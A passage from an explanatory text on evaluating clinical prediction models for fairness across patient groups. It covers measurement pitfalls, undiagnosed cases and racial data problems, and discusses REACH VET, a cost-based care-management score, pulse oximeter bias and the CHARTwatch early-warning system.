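| Cases flagged | 40 | 24 |
| Sensitivity | 54% | 32% |
| Specificity | 94% | 96% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Sensitivity is lower in B because more than half of its cases occur among people at moderate risk. The hospital could lower B's threshold to flag people with a 10% risk as well. That would raise B's sensitivity to 85% but add 351 false alarms, and people in A with the same 10% risk would get no alert.

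Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that such differences are normal. They examined several ways groups can differ, and in each case even the best possible prediction can give unequal results on at least one measure. That prediction is calibrated within each group, provided the model can use group membership where it matters. The table shows four of these cases for a model that does not use group membership.

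| How the groups differ | Example | What accounts for a gap in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Their recorded facts differ, but the same facts carry the same risk | One group is older | The mix of facts |
| The same facts carry different risks | One group breathes more polluted air, which nobody recorded | Neither the facts nor the outcome alone |
| The disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both | Pneumonia on an X-ray | How common the disease is |
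| The disease looks different in each group | Heart attacks in women and men | Neither the facts nor the outcome alone |

The third pattern is the only one in which the structure of the data alone makes sensitivity and specificity equal across groups. In the second and fourth patterns, differences in the mix of risk scores can explain the gap between groups, but only if the model already predicts as well as possible for each group. To do that, it needs information about group membership.

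Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison to the ordinary group-by-group test. An analyst picks a factor that might explain the gap, such as age, and weights the whole population to match the group's age distribution, then compares the model's score on the weighted population with its score on the group. In the example above, weighting everyone to B's mix of risks gives a sensitivity of 32%, the same as B's, so the difference in mix accounts for the entire gap.

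Analysts should choose what to control for based on what they know about the disease and how the data arose. If nobody knows the causal pattern, they can still test whether knowing a person's group improves predictions of the outcome beyond what the recorded facts allow. The team tried this on US census data. For nearly every group, knowing race or ethnicity improved predictions of who had public health insurance. It helped less in predicting who earned more than $50,000, where the recorded facts accounted for more of the differences in performance.

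A controlled comparison can also hide a model's poor performance. Suppose a model predicts badly for people over 80 because few of them were in its training data, and most people over 80 belong to group B. The model will be just as bad for the few who belong to group A, so weighting by age removes the gap between the groups. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their procedure cannot always separate this kind of poor fit from differences that a perfect model would also show. This is a serious weakness when a shortage of training records is the suspected cause of the gap. Explaining a gap also doesn't justify it, since unequal living conditions may have produced the difference in risks.

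Comparing groups on only one measure can reverse the conclusion. For example, a report on false alarms alone could rank the group with the highest share of missed cases as the best served. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models, each with a single threshold for all patients. On images from a Boston hospital, the sex with fewer false alarms also had the lower sensitivity in 102 models, compared with about 59 expected by chance. The racial group with the fewest false alarms had the lowest sensitivity in 60 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. This pattern is expected when models give one group lower scores.

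The AUC within each group measures only how well the model ranks patients against others in the same group, so Chang and colleagues also calculate the AUC across groups. They compare the chance that a random sick person in group B ranks above a random healthy person in group A with the chance that a random sick person in A ranks above a random healthy person in B. If the first is lower, B's sick patients are at a disadvantage whenever both groups compete for the same beds.

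### A higher score for Black patients

A model can appear to do better for a group that is scarce in its data, although developers usually worry that it will do worse. Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) investigated such a model in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*. The model predicts persistent opioid use after surgery, judged largely by whether patients were still filling opioid prescriptions three to six months later. Of the 24,040 surgical patients in the Michigan data, 1,175 (4.9%) were Black. The model's AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients. A second model, for people who had not recently taken opioids, had an AUC of 0.71 for Black patients and 0.59 for White patients, though that difference could be due to chance.

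Black patients in the study varied more than White patients in their other illnesses, their neighbourhoods' level of disadvantage and their predicted risk. A model can easily rank people whose risks are far apart, which is also why the AUC was higher for group A in the example above. To test this explanation, the team matched each Black patient in the test data with White patients who had similar recorded characteristics. The AUC for White patients rose to 0.88 with one match per Black patient and 0.89 with two.

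After matching, the gap shrank from 0.066 to roughly 0.04 and was no longer statistically significant. Significance is a poor guide here, because matching discarded most of the White patients, which widened the margin of error. On these estimates, patient mix accounts for perhaps a third to a half of the gap, less than the paper's title suggests.

Ladhania and colleagues suspect upstream bias, meaning unequal care or poor measurement that distorts the data before anyone trains a model. They describe their results as consistent with upstream bias, not proof of it. Matching shows that the recorded characteristics matter but not how they came to differ. The label may also contribute, because it counts filled prescriptions and so may partly measure access to opioids, which is worse for Black patients in the United States.

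Despite the high AUC, specificity was lower for Black patients, so the model wrongly flagged a larger share of those who did not become persistent users. The team recommends publishing a matched comparison whenever researchers report AUC by group.

### Cases that nobody diagnosed

The comparisons so far rely on the recorded outcomes being correct. But around 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure have no diagnosis (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026, *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*). When the records count these people as healthy, a test counts a low predicted risk for one of them as correct.

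In this reference's first example, a model flagged 80 of 100 cases in group A and 60 of 100 in group B. Suppose the cases are infections, and doctors test every infected patient in A. In B, they test 54 of the 60 infected patients the model flagged but only 10 of the 40 it missed, because the signs that raise a patient's score also prompt doctors to test.

| Group B | In reality | In the records |
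|---|---|---|
| Infected patients | 100 | 64 |
| Flagged by the model | 60 | 54 |
| Missed by the model | 40 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 84% |

Measured sensitivity is 80% in A and 84% in B, so the model appears to work slightly better for B, even though it misses twice as many infected people there. Leaving untested patients out of the analysis would not help, because the count of cases would still omit the 30 infected patients whom the model missed and who were never tested.

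Undertesting also distorts calibration. If a model's scores for group B correctly averaged 10%, the records would show an infection rate of only 6.4%, so the model would seem to overestimate risk. A hospital that recalibrated it to match the records would lower group B's scores and miss more infected people. Undertesting could explain why the rebuilt kidney model seemed to overestimate risk more for women veterans than for men, though nobody has shown that it does.

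Chang and colleagues define undertesting by comparing people at the same level of risk. Doctors who test the same share of two groups may therefore still be undertesting the sicker one.

Researchers need a second source of data to find out what health records omit. *Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2026) compared the health records of 134,513 participants in All of Us, a US research programme, with the conditions they reported themselves. People who had delayed care or struggled to afford it had less reliable records for 78% of the conditions examined. A model for type 2 diabetes had a sensitivity 9.4 percentage points lower for these people, and adding self-reported conditions raised it by 11.2 points. Self-reports are also incomplete, because people can't report a disease they don't know they have.

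Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues instead estimate missing diagnoses from the pattern of testing. Their method applies to diseases that only get worse and places each person in one of three stages: no disease, early disease or late disease. If doctors find most of a group's cases at the late stage, they probably weren't testing its early cases. The method uses the timing and results of everyone's tests to estimate how quickly the disease develops and how often doctors test each group at each stage. It then calculates the chance that each undiagnosed person in the less-tested group would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested them as often as the other group. It fills in missing diagnoses at random according to these chances, and developers train or test their model on the completed data.

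In simulations, the less-tested group had 134 cases for every 100 that an ordinary model predicted, and 102 for every 100 predicted after the correction. The team also applied the method to chronic kidney disease in UK health records, where people with diabetes had about ten times the odds of getting a particular urine test in any six months. People without diabetes had an estimated 155 cases for every 100 predicted before the correction, and 101 after it. These case counts rely on the method's own estimate because no one knows how many people without diabetes had undiagnosed disease.

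The method assumes that disease progresses from early to late at the same rate in everyone, and that doctors test people with late disease equally often in both groups. The second assumption may fail for people who struggle to see a doctor. In simulations that violated some of the assumptions, including the one about progression, the corrected model was still better calibrated than the ordinary one.

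Another approach uses a disease's known frequency in the population. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, studied breast cancer in 54,746 younger British women, about half of whom had a mammogram within ten years. About 3% of the tested women had cancer. Published statistics suggested a rate of 2% for all women of this age, which implies about 1% among those not tested. Without the 2% rate as a constraint, their model estimated that risk rises with age and then falls, contrary to earlier research.

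The constraint corrected the age pattern. Among untested women who came to a later visit, 4.1% of those in the highest fifth of estimated risk developed cancer, compared with 1.6% in the lowest. The model's estimates also suggested that Black and Asian women got fewer mammograms than their risk warranted, but there were too few of them to be sure. To compare groups with this method, a hospital would ideally have a reliable disease rate for each group, but published rates can also miss undiagnosed cases.

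Automated checks do not yet reliably separate faulty labels from a faulty model. *KAISEN* (2026) presents an auditing tool designed to do this. The tool was accurate on simulated data with only one of the two faults. When both were present, it attributed the problem to the model in 21 of 48 runs and to the labels in the other 27. In another 48 runs, the developers gave it irrelevant columns to check, and it never identified the real fault in the model. In 36 of those runs, it reported no material disparity.

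### Missing group records and broad categories

A hospital can compare groups only if it knows which patients belong to each. Of the six public collections of heart scans that Feeney and colleagues reviewed, only one already reported patients' age, sex and race. In the Boston collection they tested, earlier researchers had labelled some patients "Other", most of whom were Asian or had no recorded race. In another collection, staff had recorded race at each admission, and a patient's entries sometimes conflicted.

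When race is missing from records, US analysts often infer it from a person's surname and address. Census tables give the racial mix of people with each surname and in each neighbourhood, and analysts combine the two using Bayes' rule. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and a neighbourhood contains three times as large a share of the country's Black residents as of its White residents. The odds that someone with that surname who lives there is Black are (40/60) × 3 = 2, or a probability of 67%. An analyst who labels all such people as Black will be wrong about a third of the time.

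Such labelling errors can make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 80% for White patients and 60% for Black patients. If 20% of the cases labelled Black are really White, and 10% of those labelled White are really Black, the measured figures will be 78% and 64%, so the 20-point gap will look like 14 points. An analyst who knows both error rates can recover the true gap by dividing 14 by 0.7, which is 1 minus the sum of the two rates. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) covers methods for this kind of problem.

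That simple correction works only if the errors are unrelated to how well the model performs, which may not be true of inferred race. The method is more likely to misclassify Black patients who live in mostly White neighbourhoods, and these patients may have better records than other Black patients because they have better access to care. Those still labelled Black would then have poorer records than Black patients as a whole, and the measured gap could even be larger than the true gap.

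Even accurate racial categories can be too broad. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) analysed 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department where patients could describe their race in more detail than usual. They divided four broad racial groups into 26 narrower ones, such as Chinese, Indian and Korean patients within the Asian group. Their models predicted hospital admission, a critical outcome (death or a transfer to intensive care) and a return within 72 hours. They used four measures to assess the predictions for each outcome.

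In 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, performance varied more, on average, among the narrower groups within a broad group than among the four broad groups. Small groups vary more by chance alone, so the researchers repeated the analysis with the broad groups cut to a similar size, and the same 9 combinations showed this pattern.

The hospital's categories place Brazilian patients under "White". The models missed a larger share of admissions among Brazilian patients than among White patients as a whole, and raised fewer false alarms. Movva and colleagues think this happened because the models underpredicted risk for Brazilian patients, whom the hospital admitted less often. But perfectly accurate scores could produce the same pattern in a group with fewer high-risk people, as they did in group B.

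How well the models predicted admissions or critical outcomes was not related to the number of patients in a group. But the same recorded facts seemed to mean different things in different groups. Within three of the four broad groups, the link between the urgency score nurses assign on arrival and critical outcomes varied among the narrower groups.

Narrower groups bring back the problem of small numbers. Only about 20% of patients gave a specific group, and the 250 Cuban patients made 779 visits. If 3% of those visits led to a return within 72 hours, as in the data overall, there would be about 23 returns, and a sensitivity estimate of 80% would have a 95% interval more than 30 percentage points wide.

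## Investigations of systems already in use

Researchers tested the veterans' kidney model and the hidden Deterioration Index while nobody was relying on them, but other systems guide care for years before anyone outside examines how they affect different groups. This happened with a model that selects veterans for suicide prevention, a score that US hospitals used to offer extra care, and the finger clips called pulse oximeters.

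### REACH VET: who gets the call

Since 2017 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a model called REACH VET to find patients at high risk of suicide. Each month the model scores every patient's health record and lists the top 0.1% at each medical centre, about 6,700 people nationwide. A coordinator passes the names to clinicians, who review each veteran's treatment, get in touch and offer help such as a safety plan or more appointments. *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, looked at seven centres, whose lists for June 2021 had between 16 and 46 names.

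McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* describes how VA researchers built an early version of the model, which used 381 variables. They fitted a logistic regression to records from 2009 to 2011 of every patient who died by suicide and 1% of those who survived each month. To get a formula that was easier to run, they then used penalized regression, which adds a penalty to the loss for each variable and keeps a variable only if it lowers the average loss by more than its penalty. When two variables carry much the same information, one of them usually drops out.

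That left 61 variables. Many overlap, such as a suicide attempt in the past month, six months and 18 months. Others cover psychiatric hospital stays, emergency visits, prescriptions, diagnoses from depression to lupus, homelessness, age, sex, race and region. Three are interaction terms, which count only when two facts are both true. Two of these apply only to men, one to those who are divorced and the other to those who are widowed. The list has no variable for intimate partner violence or for military sexual trauma, the agency's term for sexual assault or harassment during service.

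GAO printed the whole list in September 2022, but the public criticism came later. In February 2024 Disabled American Veterans (DAV), a membership organisation, published a review of research on women's mental health. DAV's *Women Veterans* objected that REACH VET took men as its baseline and left out sexual trauma, a known risk factor. In May a newsroom that covers women's issues followed with an investigation based on documents and interviews. The Fuller Project's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that the model gave preference to divorced and widowed men but to no group of women. (The entry on the AI Incident Database's *Survivors of military sexual trauma* page carries the date 23 May 2024, seven years after the model went into use.)

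DAV's complaint makes more sense as one about the training data, in which most of the deaths were men's. The word "baseline" can mislead here because, in a formula with a term for divorced men, women are the reference group and get no extra points.

### Little power on average, perhaps a lot for women

Matthew Miller, the agency's head of suicide prevention, told The Fuller Project that VA had considered sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables but left it out because it was not among "the most powerful" predictors. He said divorce and the death of a spouse predicted suicide in men but not in women. Another official denied that the model favours men. The official told reporters for Nextgov/FCW's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* that the model prioritizes whoever is at highest risk, though being male "does have a positive value".

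Adding points for being male is not in itself a flaw in a suicide risk model. DAV gives age-adjusted suicide rates of 35.9 per 100,000 for male veterans and 17.5 for female veterans. A model that gave the same score to a man and a woman who were otherwise identical might well be wrong about both.

A variable counts as "powerful" if it improves predictions on average across all patients, which can hide its value for a small group. If women are a tenth of patients and those two rates apply to them, about one suicide in 20 is a woman's, so the benefit of a variable that improves predictions only for women is diluted roughly twentyfold in the average. Minimizing average loss has the same effect on the weights given to variables.

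About one in three women and one in 50 men tell a VA clinician that they experienced military sexual trauma. If, for illustration, this trauma doubled a woman's risk of suicide, and the average rate among women stayed at 17.5, the rate would be about 26 among women who report the trauma and 13 among the rest. Half of the women who died by suicide would be survivors, which makes the variable important for women. But a survivor's rate would still be lower than the average man's, and adding the variable would hardly change who is in the top 0.1%.

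Poor records would weaken the variable further. In *Veterans Health Administration Screening for Military Sexual Trauma*, Hargrave, Inslicht and Byers (2022) report that the agency's screening may miss over half of cases among midlife women. Suppose a third of women have recorded trauma, a third have unrecorded trauma, and a third have none. If trauma doubles the risk, women with a "no" in their records have an average risk 1.5 times that of women without trauma, because half of them are survivors. The recorded variable would then show a risk ratio of 1.33 (2 divided by 1.5) instead of 2, and a selection procedure could easily discard it. Naomi Mathis of DAV told Nextgov/FCW that an agency that knows trauma is underreported should be careful about calling it statistically insignificant.

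A machine-learning analysis cited by DAV, of people who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan, provides some direct evidence that risk factors differ by sex. The factors linked to suicidal thoughts were depression, post-traumatic stress and physical complaints in men, and sexual trauma during deployment, depression and post-traumatic stress in women. However, the study examined suicidal thoughts, while REACH VET predicts deaths.

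None of this proves that the model fails to capture survivors' risk, because it may capture much of that risk indirectly. Trauma often leads to depression, psychiatric admissions or suicide attempts, which are all on the list of 61 variables. The agency had cautioned, in a report that GAO cites, that a variable's exclusion does not mean it is unrelated to suicide.

Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, looked at another group, veterans who had recently been in jail, in prison or before a court. The model has no variable for legal trouble either, but it still flagged these veterans disproportionately through indirect information. They were 0.8% of patients and 11.8% of those it flagged.

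VA has the data to test whether the omission matters, which neither the list of variables nor the agency's reply can show. The test would compare predicted with observed suicides among women who reported trauma and women who did not. If the first group died by suicide more often than their scores implied, the omission mattered. GAO reported in April 2022 that a study of the model's performance by age, sex and race was under way. In 2024 the agency told Nextgov/FCW that it had tested the model for fairness across key demographic groups, but its statement included no figures. It also declined to give The Fuller Project data on the veterans it had flagged unless the newsroom filed a formal freedom of information request.

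### Too few deaths for a test by sex

The obvious test would be weak even with full access. Harris and colleagues, who could use the agency's records, recalculated the scores for five months of 2018. In an average month there were 6.3 million patients and 179 suicides. The model flagged 6,276 patients a month, of whom an average of 3.4 died by suicide. Flagged patients died by suicide at 19 times the rate of other patients, but the model missed 98.1% of the suicides.

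Harris and colleagues did not report results by sex. If women account for about one in 20 suicides, about nine women die by suicide each month, or 110 a year. At the overall sensitivity of 1.9%, the model would flag two of them. If its sensitivity for women were half as high, it would flag one. No statistical test could distinguish the two sensitivities within a reasonable time. For veterans with legal trouble, the sensitivity of 17.6% means the model flagged about 3 of 17 deaths, and the margin of error runs from 3% to 43%.

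The harm is also limited because the model reaches about 2% of the patients who die. The Fuller Project set its findings beside a 24% rise in the suicide rate of women veterans between 2020 and 2021, compared with 6% for men, but the model cannot explain much of that rise, whatever its faults. A woman whom the model wrongly passes over loses the review and the phone call. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, the agency's 2021 study, linked these to more completed appointments, more safety plans and fewer recorded suicide attempts. McCarthy reports no significant link with deaths.

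Suicide attempts would be easier to study than deaths because they are far more common. Harris and colleagues counted 2,236 attempts or deaths a month, of which the model identified 14.5%. A model trained to predict deaths will tend to rank men above women, but one trained to predict attempts might well not, because women veterans are about twice as likely as male veterans to attempt suicide (12% against 6%, according to DAV). The programme's documented benefit is fewer attempts, which is a decent reason to choose people by their risk of an attempt, or of either outcome, as Harris and colleagues suggest trying. But death is the worse outcome, and because the list has a fixed length, each person added for their risk of an attempt would displace someone at higher predicted risk of dying.

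### Version 2.0

The revision was already under way when newspapers reported the story. *Statement of Naomi Mathis* (Mathis, 2024) records her telling a Senate committee on 10 April, about six weeks before the investigation appeared, that DAV was pleased to learn of the revision. GAO had listed plans to try new predictors as early as 2022. Outside pressure may still have affected what went into the new model. In September 2024 Senator Jon Tester introduced a bill that would have required risk factors "weighted for women", and the agency said it was considering partner violence, sexual trauma, pregnancy, endometriosis and ovarian cysts.

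REACH VET 2.0 went into use in June 2025, according to McCarthy. It includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as variables and leaves out race and ethnicity, according to a December 2025 news report, *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*. By then the programme had flagged more than 130,000 veterans since 2017, and Congress had included language encouraging predictive modelling in the agency's budget.

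Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary, *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, describes a much larger model that uses 650 predictors and the records of more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019. The summary calls the model's performance "equitable" across demographic groups but doesn't give the figures for women and men or specify which measure was equal.

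With roughly 110 suicides by women a year, four years of records contain perhaps 440, fewer than the number of predictors in the model. Adding sexual trauma as a predictor lets the model take it into account, but the weight it gets for women still depends on those few hundred deaths. If the agency still ranks men and women together and selects the top 0.1%, women's lower suicide rate will keep most of them off the list even when their scores are accurate.

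Dropping race raises a similar doubt. *Characterizing veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high suicide risk* found that veterans who died by suicide despite a moderate or low rating tended to be older, married, and Black, Native American or Pacific Islander. Those rated low also had more missing data. Removing the race variable takes away any points a veteran got for being white, but it doesn't fix the missing data. As the colorectal cancer example showed, it can also hide real racial differences in what a record means. Only a new comparison of scores with deaths can show whether 2.0 finds more of these veterans.

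### Care management: a good forecast of the wrong thing

Critics of REACH VET could see which variables the model used but not its results. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had far better access to the system they investigated in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They studied a commercial score that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for care management, which provides extra attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. The model used insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year.

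The team obtained the scores and health records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large teaching hospital. If the score measures need, two people with the same score should be about equally ill. The central test therefore compared the number of active chronic conditions in Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where patients qualified for the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients were also more severely ill than White patients with the same score, according to measures such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

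They then made the same comparison for costs. At equal scores, Black and White patients had about the same costs. The model predicted costs, as its developers had trained it to do, and was reasonably well calibrated for both groups. It would therefore have passed a group-by-group test against its recorded label, cost.

The fault came from training the model to predict patients' costs rather than how ill they were. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients because they received less care. If two hypothetical patients had the same four illnesses but one cost $12,000 a year and the other $10,200, a program with an $11,000 threshold would offer help only to the first, even if the model predicted both costs perfectly.

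Adding more Black patients to the training data would not have fixed this problem. The model would have predicted their costs more accurately, but those costs would still have understated their illness. The researchers showed this by training new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

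Another pair of figures from the study is better known. Nazer, Zatarah and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in artificial intelligence algorithms and recommendations for mitigation*, report that remedying the disparity increased the Black share of patients receiving additional care from 17.7% to 46.5%. That increase was simulated, and no hospital had enrolled patients in those proportions. Obermeyer and colleagues repeatedly swapped the healthiest White patients above the automatic threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The 46.5% measures how far the score was from ranking people by illness.

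The vendor repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients in its own national data and found the same pattern. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health. The new label cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores by 84%. The paper did not name the company, but newspapers identified it as Optum. New York State's regulators wrote to its parent, UnitedHealth Group, demanding that it show the product did not discriminate or stop using it.

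The effect on patients is much less clear, because the 84% comes from a test on the company's data and doesn't measure who got help afterwards. A better label in the vendor's product affects a hospital's patients only if the hospital adopts it and uses it to choose who enters its programme. Any gaps in recorded diagnoses also carry over into the new label.

### Pulse oximeters: a curve fitted to volunteers

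A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and measures how much each fluctuates with the pulse. It then turns the ratio of the two fluctuations, R, into an estimate of oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen. To fit the curve for that conversion, manufacturers have healthy volunteers breathe air that is low in oxygen while someone draws blood from an artery. A textbook approximation of the result is

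saturation = 110 − 25R

An R of 0.72 gives a reading of 92%. If skin pigment lowers R to 0.60 while the true saturation is still 92%, the clip will show 95%.

The curve is a very small prediction model, and its training data came from volunteers who were mostly light-skinned. US guidance from 2013 asked manufacturers to check accuracy on at least ten healthy people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more.

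Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the consequences in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020). Doctors treating very ill patients often send arterial blood to the laboratory, which measures oxygen saturation directly, so the team searched existing records for pulse oximeter readings and blood samples taken within ten minutes of each other. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, which most doctors would find acceptable, they counted how often the blood sample showed a saturation below 88%, which is dangerously low.

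| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital, 2020 | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 17.0% | 6.2% |

In both sets of records, the clip missed low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. The comparison has three weaknesses: it includes only patients whose doctors ordered a blood test, oxygen can change within ten minutes, and race is a crude stand-in for skin colour. The first two would also affect White patients, so they could explain a gap this large only if they affected Black patients far more. The third probably makes the effect of dark skin look smaller than it is.

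Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin had reported the same problem in 1990. They found that a target pulse oximeter reading of 92% was reliable for White patients on ventilators, but Black patients needed a target of 95%. The devices stayed in use for the next three decades, and manufacturers changed little about how they tested them. The problem got wide attention only during the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals used the readings to sort patients.

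Regulators then responded slowly. The US Food and Drug Administration warned in February 2021 that skin pigmentation can make pulse oximeter readings inaccurate, and it called expert panels in 2022 and 2024. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance that raised the recommended test group from ten people to at least 150, spread across the range of skin tones. The guidance is for new devices and does not by itself address the oximeters already on wards. In Britain, an independent review commissioned by the government reported on bias in medical devices, including oximeters, in March 2024.

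Inaccurate oxygen readings also affect models that use them as inputs. Nazer and colleagues point out that such a model may add to disparities even if Black patients are well represented in its training data. When the reading is too high for a patient who is short of oxygen, an early-warning score ranks that patient's risk too low. A model could learn to correct for this only if its training data included accurate outcomes and an input that identified the affected patients, but most records contain no measure of skin tone.

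### What the investigators could see

| System | Who raised the problem | What they worked from | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH VET | A veterans' organisation and a newsroom | A published list of variables, research reviews, interviews | Whether the model misses more of the women at risk |
| Care-management score | University researchers | Scores, costs and full health records | Who got help after the label changed |
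| Pulse oximeter | Hospital doctors | Paired measurements in ordinary records | How much of the gap comes from skin tone itself |

The doctors who tested the oximeter needed the least cooperation. They knew nothing about the device's internal curve, but they didn't need the manufacturers' help because hospitals already had a better measurement of the same quantity. Obermeyer and colleagues needed a hospital willing to share scores and records, and they also used a second measure, illness, that the model had not been trained on. The critics of REACH VET had the most detailed view of a model's contents but the least evidence of its effects on people, so they could use the published list of variables to raise a suspicion but not to confirm it.

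Access to data also limits which harms investigators can detect. Nazer and colleagues note that Canada and France do not record race and ethnicity in their national health databases, and that most datasets lack information on disability. Without data on race, nobody could repeat the care-management study's comparison by race, so a lack of reported racial bias in France would not be evidence that French models are unbiased.

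These three cases don't show whether such failures are common or rare. People investigated them because something looked wrong, because the records existed and, for REACH VET, because the story mattered to readers. Researchers and editors are also less likely to publish a finding that a model treats everyone alike. Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* reports that the veterans' agency listed 227 uses of AI in its 2024 inventory. Testing a random sample of 30 of them by sex and race would give a better estimate of how common these failures are than another dozen investigations that began with a complaint.

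## Studies of what happened to patients after a model was switched on

A risk score helps a patient only if staff act on it and the action works. Suppose a ward model is equally accurate for two groups of 1,000 patients, and 100 patients in each group deteriorate. The table shows three scenarios for how staff respond to the scores and how well their actions work.

| | Group A | Group B, if staff respond less often | Group B, if the action suits patients less well |
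|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients flagged | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Patients for whom staff act | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Share of those saved by the action | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 |
| Lives saved | 12 | 8 | 6 |

A group-by-group test would find a sensitivity of 80% for every group, but the groups may not benefit equally. Staff may respond less often to patients whose language they don't speak or whose complaints they tend to discount. The action may also suit some patients badly, as when a hospital offers follow-up calls to people without a phone. A group can also gain more than others from the same score if staff used to overlook its members. Researchers can measure these effects only by comparing what happened to each group with and without the model.

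### CHARTwatch, before and after

The main evaluation of CHARTwatch, the Toronto early-warning system, compared patients admitted to general medicine from November 2016 to June 2020 with those admitted from November 2020 to June 2022, when staff were getting its alerts. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reported a significant 26% fall in unanticipated deaths. According to the SGEM (2024), a podcast that appraises medical research, 2.1% of patients died before the alerts began and 1.6% after, an adjusted risk ratio of 0.74 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.00). If seven patients had had a different outcome, the result would not have been statistically significant. Four of the researchers co-invented the system and may later get a stake in the start-up that has since acquired it.

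The death rate also fell from 2.1% to 1.9% (a ratio of 0.89) on the heart, kidney and lung wards, which did not use CHARTwatch. Dividing the ratio of 0.74 with CHARTwatch by 0.89 gives 0.83, a fall of about 17% beyond the change on the other wards. A rough 95% interval for the 0.83 runs from 0.52 to 1.32, so the result is compatible with no effect.

These figures count only "non-palliative" deaths. According to Pou-Prom and colleagues, CHARTwatch also emails the palliative care team a daily list of patients with a first high-risk score, and the team asks the doctors whether a consultation would help. If the emails moved more dying patients into palliative care, those deaths would probably no longer be counted, even if no one had lived longer.

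In *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model*, Colacci, Pou-Prom, Siddiqi and colleagues (2025) broke the results down by patients' age, sex, homelessness, and their neighbourhood's material resources and share of racialised people and newcomers. They calculated scores for patients who came before the model was switched on, to find out whom it would have flagged, and then weighted the patients to make the two periods comparable. For example, if 70 patients of a certain age and illness came in the earlier period and 30 in the later one, each earlier patient counts as 0.3 of a person and each later patient as 0.7, so that both periods contribute 21. This weighting balances only what the hospital recorded, so it can't correct for a change in staffing or for the pandemic's effect on how the ward ran.

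Sensitivity was similar across the groups. Specificity was lower for the oldest patients than for younger ones, but did not differ meaningfully by sex, homelessness or neighbourhood. The age difference may only reflect a larger share of high-risk patients among the oldest, but false alarms still made older people who were not about to deteriorate more likely to be woken for extra checks.

After the launch, nurses recorded vital signs more often in every group, and antibiotic use went up. Use of glucocorticoids, a type of steroid, rose among patients from neighbourhoods with more resources and among patients from neighbourhoods with fewer racialised people and newcomers. That might be a sign of unequal treatment, but the study would have to compare the rises directly to show that they differ, because a significant rise in one group and a non-significant rise in another are not enough to establish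 a difference.

No group had a significant change in deaths after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. This is unsurprising, because small groups would have had few deaths. The 13,649 general medicine patients in the main evaluation had between 220 and 290 non-palliative deaths over the two periods combined, so a group that made up 5% of patients and died at the average rate would have had 11 to 14.

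### The rise in code status orders

The largest change was among homeless patients, whose rate of new code status orders rose from 2.7% before CHARTwatch to 27.5% after, while other patients had no significant change. A code status order records what staff should do if a patient's heart stops, from full resuscitation to none.

Colacci and colleagues interpret this as care that homeless patients had been missing. The response to an alert includes a conversation about the patient's goals, and homeless patients had fewer such orders to begin with. A standard response may therefore have reached people whom doctors had overlooked when relying on their judgement.

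The same figures could also mean something worse, that the alerts led staff to steer homeless patients towards less treatment, perhaps in a hurried conversation with no relative present. Researchers could check this by reading the orders. If most asked for full resuscitation, the worry would largely disappear. If most limited treatment, the next step would be to compare them with orders for housed patients of the same age, illness and risk score, and to read the notes for who took part in the conversation and whether the patient later changed the decision. Colacci and colleagues found no significant change in deaths or intensive-care transfers among homeless patients, but the group was so small that a harmful change in either could have gone undetected.

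The study may also have missed many homeless patients, because it identified them by applying a validated algorithm to routine records. *Homeless Services Data vs Health Records to Recognize Homelessness* (2025) compared US hospital records with those of homeless services and found that the hospital had potentially missed homelessness in 130 of 332 admissions (39%). The missed patients were younger on average and more often had family with them. If the Toronto records have similar gaps, the rise in orders applies to the patients whose homelessness was most visible, and the comparison group includes some homeless patients.

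The hospital had no usable data on race, gender identity or language, so the researchers used neighbourhoods instead. Like inferring race from addresses, this can hide part of a gap between individuals. There were also no data on how clinicians responded to each alert, so nobody can tell whether a difference in care came from the scores or from clinicians' responses to them.

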